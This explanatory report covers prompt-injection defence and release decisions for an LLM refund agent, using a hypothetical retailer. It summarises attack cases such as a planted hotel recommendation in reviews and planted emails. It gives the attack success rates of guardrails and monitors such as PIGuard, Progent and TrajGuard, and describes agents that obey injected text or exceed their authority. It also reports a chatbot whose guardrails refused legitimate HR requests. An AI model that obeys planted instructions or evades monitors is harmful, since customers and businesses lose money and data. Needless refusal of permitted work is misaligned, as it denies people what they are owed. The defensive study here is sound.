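*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that blocked every AgentDojo attack except one. In that case, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, so the paper reasonably attributes this result to AgentDojo's scoring, which only checked for the other hotel's name. But a false claim about a recall could reach a customer in the same way.

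The retailer can prevent some false answers by having code insert the official recall notice word for word. It can't write fixed text for every question, so it also needs to test the agent's answers and check them while the agent is running.

### Limits or detection and training

Willison would put most of the effort into limiting what an application can do. He argues that a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a paper in which 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere take a similar view. They propose agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and they consider the added security worth the lost flexibility.

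Results from Ma and colleagues support this position. On GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, the classifier PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed against 28.0 percent of adaptive ones. That failure rate rose to 54.2 percent when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to suit the user's request, reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 7.7 percent. ROPE, a system built by several of the same researchers, checks where sensitive values came from. Progent and ROPE each lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points.

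Strict limits may not suit real work, which is the case for detection and training. Progent lost much more usefulness in AgentDyn, because it is hard to choose the right permissions when an agent has many tools. Dingeto and Leeney, whose company built a competing classifier, argue that fixed rules work only when a company can list its policies in advance. But the retailer can list some of its policies, such as a refund cap, which works regardless of what is in the email.

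A better objection is that an attack may need only actions the agent is allowed to take. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes 14 cases in which the attack used the same type of action as the user's real task, so a limit on action types couldn't separate the attack from the task. A monitor that checks the whole task might detect the difference. Zhu and Yang built one, TrajGuard, which compares an agent's behaviour with harmful sequences that their automated attacker found. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo to nearly zero without making the agent much less useful, but an adaptive attacker might find a sequence that TrajGuard doesn't detect.

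Models have also improved enough that ordinary tests may show the drawbacks of limits but not their benefits. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's standard Slack attacks, even with no policies in place. A company that relied on this result might remove its limits, even though stronger attackers still succeed against leading models.

The right balance depends mainly on whether the company can list the actions an application needs, and on how much harm a mistake could do. Strict limits suit payments, refunds, password changes and bulk exports of customer data, because these need few actions and a mistake can be expensive or impossible to reverse. The retailer can also use limits to reduce approval fatigue, letting small refunds to the original card go through automatically and requiring approval only for other refunds.

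A research assistant that reads hundreds of websites depends more on detection and training, because nobody can predict every step it will need to take. It should still run in a sandbox without private data. Coding agents can work freely on an isolated copy of the code, but their changes should pass a separate check before reaching customers. A public chatbot that only answers questions has few actions to restrict, so most of the effort should go into testing and improving its answers.

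## Deciding whether an application is safe enough to release

No test can rule out every failure, so a company that releases an application has to decide which failures it will accept, how often, and who is responsible for that decision. It mostly has to decide this itself, because neither US guidance nor the EU's AI Act sets an acceptable failure rate for an application such as a refund agent.

### From a written policy to a staged release

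The retailer starts with a written policy that lists what the agent should do and what it must never do. It then names one person who can stop the launch and must accept the remaining risk in writing. In its trust survey, McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on a four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those without one. This is weak evidence that owners prevent failures, because the scale measures practices, including governance itself. But without an owner, each team can easily assume that another has checked the agent.

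The owner sets a limit for each type of failure before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, a team with a launch date next week will tend to find whatever rate it measured acceptable. For an agent that handles 200,000 conversations a month, the limits might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Limit | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a legitimate request | Low | 3% of legitimate requests | Tests on ordinary requests |
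| Pays a refund the policy forbids | Medium | 0.02% of conversations, £50 each | Attack tests, and a cap in the refund function |
| Shows a customer someone else's data | High | No known way to cause it | Code that opens only one customer's records, and attacks on that code |
| Says a recalled product is safe | High | No known way to cause it | Code that inserts the official notice, and repeated questions about every recalled product |

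Tests alone cannot show that the severe failures stay below a strict limit, since even 3,000 test runs without one are consistent with up to 200 failures a month. The retailer therefore relies on code to prevent these failures where it can, and uses the tests to look for ways around the code.

When a test exceeds a limit, the developers fix the cause, then rerun the failed case along with new attacks and ordinary requests. The developers should not see all the tests, or they might fix only the cases they know about.

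The agent can then go live in stages. At first it might only draft refunds for employees to approve. Next it might handle 1 percent of conversations, or 2,000 a month. A month without failures at this stage is weak evidence of safety, because a failure that occurs in 0.02 percent of conversations has only a one in three chance of appearing that month. At 10 percent of conversations, the chance is 98 percent.

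The retailer also needs to be able to stop the agent quickly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends scoring incidents by severity, having a mechanism to block or terminate an agent, and running drills. In a drill, the retailer might time its staff as they switch off refunds and cancel the agent's credentials. At 200,000 conversations a month, each hour of delay exposes about 280 more conversations.

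The agencies also want companies to track near-misses, such as a forbidden refund that only the cap prevented. The retailer should turn each incident and near-miss into a test case. However, the agencies count an action as a "control incident" only if nobody instructed it, which excludes cases where an agent obeys a planted email. The retailer needs to count both kinds, because it loses the same money either way.

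### When to test again

The retailer should repeat its tests when:

- the supplier changes the model, its default settings or the way it routes requests
- developers change the system prompt, a tool, a permission or a guardrail's threshold
- the agent starts to read a new kind of text, such as product reviews
- the refund policy changes or a manufacturer recalls a product
- an incident, a near-miss or a newly published attack reveals a weakness the tests did not cover
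- three months pass without any of these, since a supplier may change something without notice.

How much to retest can depend on the change. After a small edit to the system prompt, rerunning the saved cases and a set of ordinary requests may be enough. A new model needs a new search for attacks. The agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment after a serious incident, before the agent resumes work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that, under the guidance, leadership should be satisfied with the risk assessment before a deployment starts or resumes.

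### What 40 wrongful refunds cost

Suppose the agent pays a wrongful refund in 0.02 percent of its 200,000 monthly conversations, or 40 cases. The shop also sells furniture and bulk orders, and each case costs it £5,000. The expected loss per month is the number of conversations times the failure rate times the cost of a failure:

200,000 × 0.0002 × £5,000 = £200,000

Halving the failure rate, perhaps with a better guardrail, would save £100,000 a month. A £50 cap on what the agent can pay without an employee's approval would cut the loss to £2,000 a month, even if the agent were fooled just as often. Halving the failure rate would then save only another £1,000 a month. On refunds alone, the retailer should add the cap first, and may find that the guardrail isn't worth its price.

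This calculation leaves out several costs. Employees have to review refunds above the cap. If 4,000 honest customers a month are owed more than £50 and each review takes three minutes, that is 200 hours of work a month. The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they approve four of the 40 wrongful refunds, the company loses £20,000, ten times the predicted loss.

Attackers may respond to the cap by claiming many refunds. A gang that obtained 4,000 refunds of £50 would bring the loss back to £200,000, so the retailer also needs limits per account and per day.

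The failure rate is uncertain. If the retailer estimated 0.02 percent from two failures in 10,000 realistic test conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.07 percent. That range implies a monthly loss of £24,000 to £720,000 without a cap, and about £240 to £7,200 with one. The cap therefore makes the decision depend much less on a failure rate that nobody can estimate precisely.

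The calculation covers only refunds. A leak of customer records or a fire caused by a recalled kettle could cost far more than a year of refund fraud, and the cap wouldn't prevent either. The calculation also doesn't compare the agent with employees, who pay some wrongful refunds too. The agent may save enough in wages to justify a loss on refunds.

### US guidance

The guidance on incidents is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although NIST, NSA and CISA say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase in the guidance's title does not limit it to superhuman systems.

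More specific guidance for companies like the retailer is still unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. NIST plans separate versions for LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. By October 20, 2026, it had released only an outline for predictive AI, which doesn't cover a refund agent. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, is a preliminary draft, and NIST is reviewing comments on it.

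No US agency requires the retailer to follow the profile, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that it could become a practical benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs (*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, 2026). If the retailer's agent leaks customer data, a plaintiff's lawyer might ask why the retailer ignored the profile. This is a reason to keep records of tests and decisions.

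### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but a company's duties under it depend on its role and on what the application does. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its authority. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. A British retailer that runs its own branded agent for French customers would therefore be both a provider and a deployer.

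| Duty | Applies from | Does it cover the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Mark generated text so that software can detect it | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | Probably, though there are exceptions |
| Take measures to support AI literacy among staff | February 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Yes |
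| Oversee, monitor and keep logs of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for most uses | No |

Customers must be told at the start of their first interaction that they are talking to an AI system. National authorities enforce this rule for most applications, and fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original text required them to ensure it.

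The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The refund agent is not among these examples, but the retailer could have these duties if it also used AI to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous, report serious incidents immediately, and keep logs for at least six months. Most of these steps would also be sensible for a refund agent.

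An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a system already on the market by December 2, 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. AI in certain regulated products has a later date, August 2, 2028. Articles written before the amendment may give the old date, so a company should check its plans against the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

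None of these duties requires the refund agent to resist a specific share of prompt injections. The retailer can satisfy the transparency rule with a clear notice and still have an agent that pays refunds it shouldn't. Ordinary law also applies, as it did in the Air Canada case.

### What insurers exclude and cover

Many business policies neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it accounts for more than 90 percent of insured AI risk, according to the broker Aon. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a growing split between insurers that want to exclude these losses and those that want to sell cover for them.

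Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. If the retailer's policy had this exclusion, it might not pay for a fire that started after the agent said a recalled kettle was safe. The exclusion would make little difference to fraudulent refunds, which general liability insurance doesn't normally cover because they are the retailer's own loss.

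It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. AIG and Chubb can use them, but that doesn't mean they have added them to customers' policies. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurer Berkley has a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions, as might be expected of a company that negotiates for insurance buyers. It plans to tell clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes one.

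Cyber insurance has changed less so far. The British law firm Stewarts writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would deny cover to the victim of an attack by an AI agent. But the cyber policy of the company that runs the agent will not automatically cover damage the agent does to others. The retailer should therefore ask its insurer whether it is covered for attacks on its agent and, separately, for harm its agent causes.

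Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. From January 1, 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists agents that exceed their authority, misdirected transactions and inaccurate output among the risks the policy addresses. The retailer would need to check whether a refund to a fraudster counts as a misdirected transaction, and how much of each loss it would have to pay itself. Insurers often base the price of AI cover on simulated tests, so good test records may help a company get cover.

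### How to read a vendor's claim

If a vendor offers the retailer a guardrail that "blocks 99 percent of attacks", the retailer should ask which application the vendor tested. A result from a chatbot without tools is weak evidence of how well the guardrail would protect an agent that pays refunds. The retailer should also ask whether the attacks came from a fixed list or from an attacker that could adapt to the guardrail.

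The number of distinct strategies can matter more than the number of attacks. Suppose the vendor ran 1,000 attacks and the ten that succeeded all used the same strategy. If the vendor tried that strategy only ten times, it worked every time, and an attacker who discovers it has little reason to try the strategies that failed in the other 990 attacks.

The retailer also needs to know who or what judged that an attack had failed, and how often people checked those judgments. It needs the false-alarm rate on traffic like its own, because a guardrail that wrongly blocks 2 percent of conversations would affect about 4,000 honest customers a month. It should ask who paid for the test and whether the vendor could choose which results to publish. A vendor's own figures can be correct, but a test on questions the vendor has never seen is more convincing. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that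 tests models on data it keeps hidden, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The same questions help a buyer judge certificates. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy for such agents backed by AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* says the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. A buyer should ask for those rates. It should also ask whether the tests included an agent with the buyer's own instructions and refund tool, and whether the insurance would pay the buyer or only ElevenLabs.

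The startup behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also works on insurance for agents. Insurers have a reason to want accurate tests, because they lose money if a certified agent they insure causes damage. But AIUC also benefits when more companies seek certification, so the certificate doesn't replace the retailer's own tests.

### Do testing and guardrails speed up deployment?

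Automated testing tools could plausibly speed up release decisions, because a security team that can see test results may approve a launch sooner than one that has to rely on the developers' assurances. AIUC's co-founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards together create confidence in adopting AI, but he has a commercial interest in that prediction. There is little published evidence on how much time the testing tools save.

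BCG, a consulting firm that makes an open-source testing toolkit called ARTKIT, describes one case in *Scale GenAI Responsibly and Confidently with Human + Automated Testing and Evaluation*. An unnamed client uses a chatbot to handle some HR requests from its 26,000 employees. Tests found that the chatbot gave nonsensical answers to some reasonable questions, and that its guardrails were so strict that they refused legitimate requests as well as malicious ones. BCG says the client found a better balance after repeated rounds of testing.

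This case shows one way testing could help a project. A chatbot that refuses reasonable questions may never get past its pilot, and tests can give a company the evidence it needs to loosen a guardrail safely. But BCG doesn't report a launch date, how much time was saved, or a comparison with a similar project that didn't use the toolkit. It says only that such testing "can lead to accelerated user acceptance", so the case is better evidence that ARTKIT finds faults than that it speeds up deployment.

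In McKinsey's trust survey, organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had a large effect on their profits, including effects above 5 percent of operating profit. McKinsey concludes that this spending is key to getting value from AI, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that the spending caused the larger effects.

Company size could produce the same pattern. Suppose 20 percent of large companies and 5 percent of small ones make big profits from AI, whatever they spend on risk. The survey covers 200 large companies and 300 small ones, and 100 of the large ones spend $25 million. Of those 100, 20 percent would report big profits, compared with about 9 percent of the other 400. The spending would appear to double a company's chances even though it had no effect.

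Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a company that already earns a lot from AI has more money to spend on managing risk and more to protect. Some respondents may also overestimate the value of programmes they run.

McKinsey's other results don't settle the question either. The average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, but in the larger survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, the share of respondents who credited AI with any operating profit did not rise, and the share of high performers stayed at about 6 percent. If better risk work quickly raised profits, we might expect some increase. But the two surveys had different respondents, and the benefits could take more than a year to appear.

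A company with many AI projects could get better evidence by introducing automated testing in some randomly chosen projects before the others. It could then use its own records to compare how long projects in each group took to get from a finished pilot to launch, how many were cancelled, and how many incidents followed. The incidents matter because a team can also launch faster by testing less.
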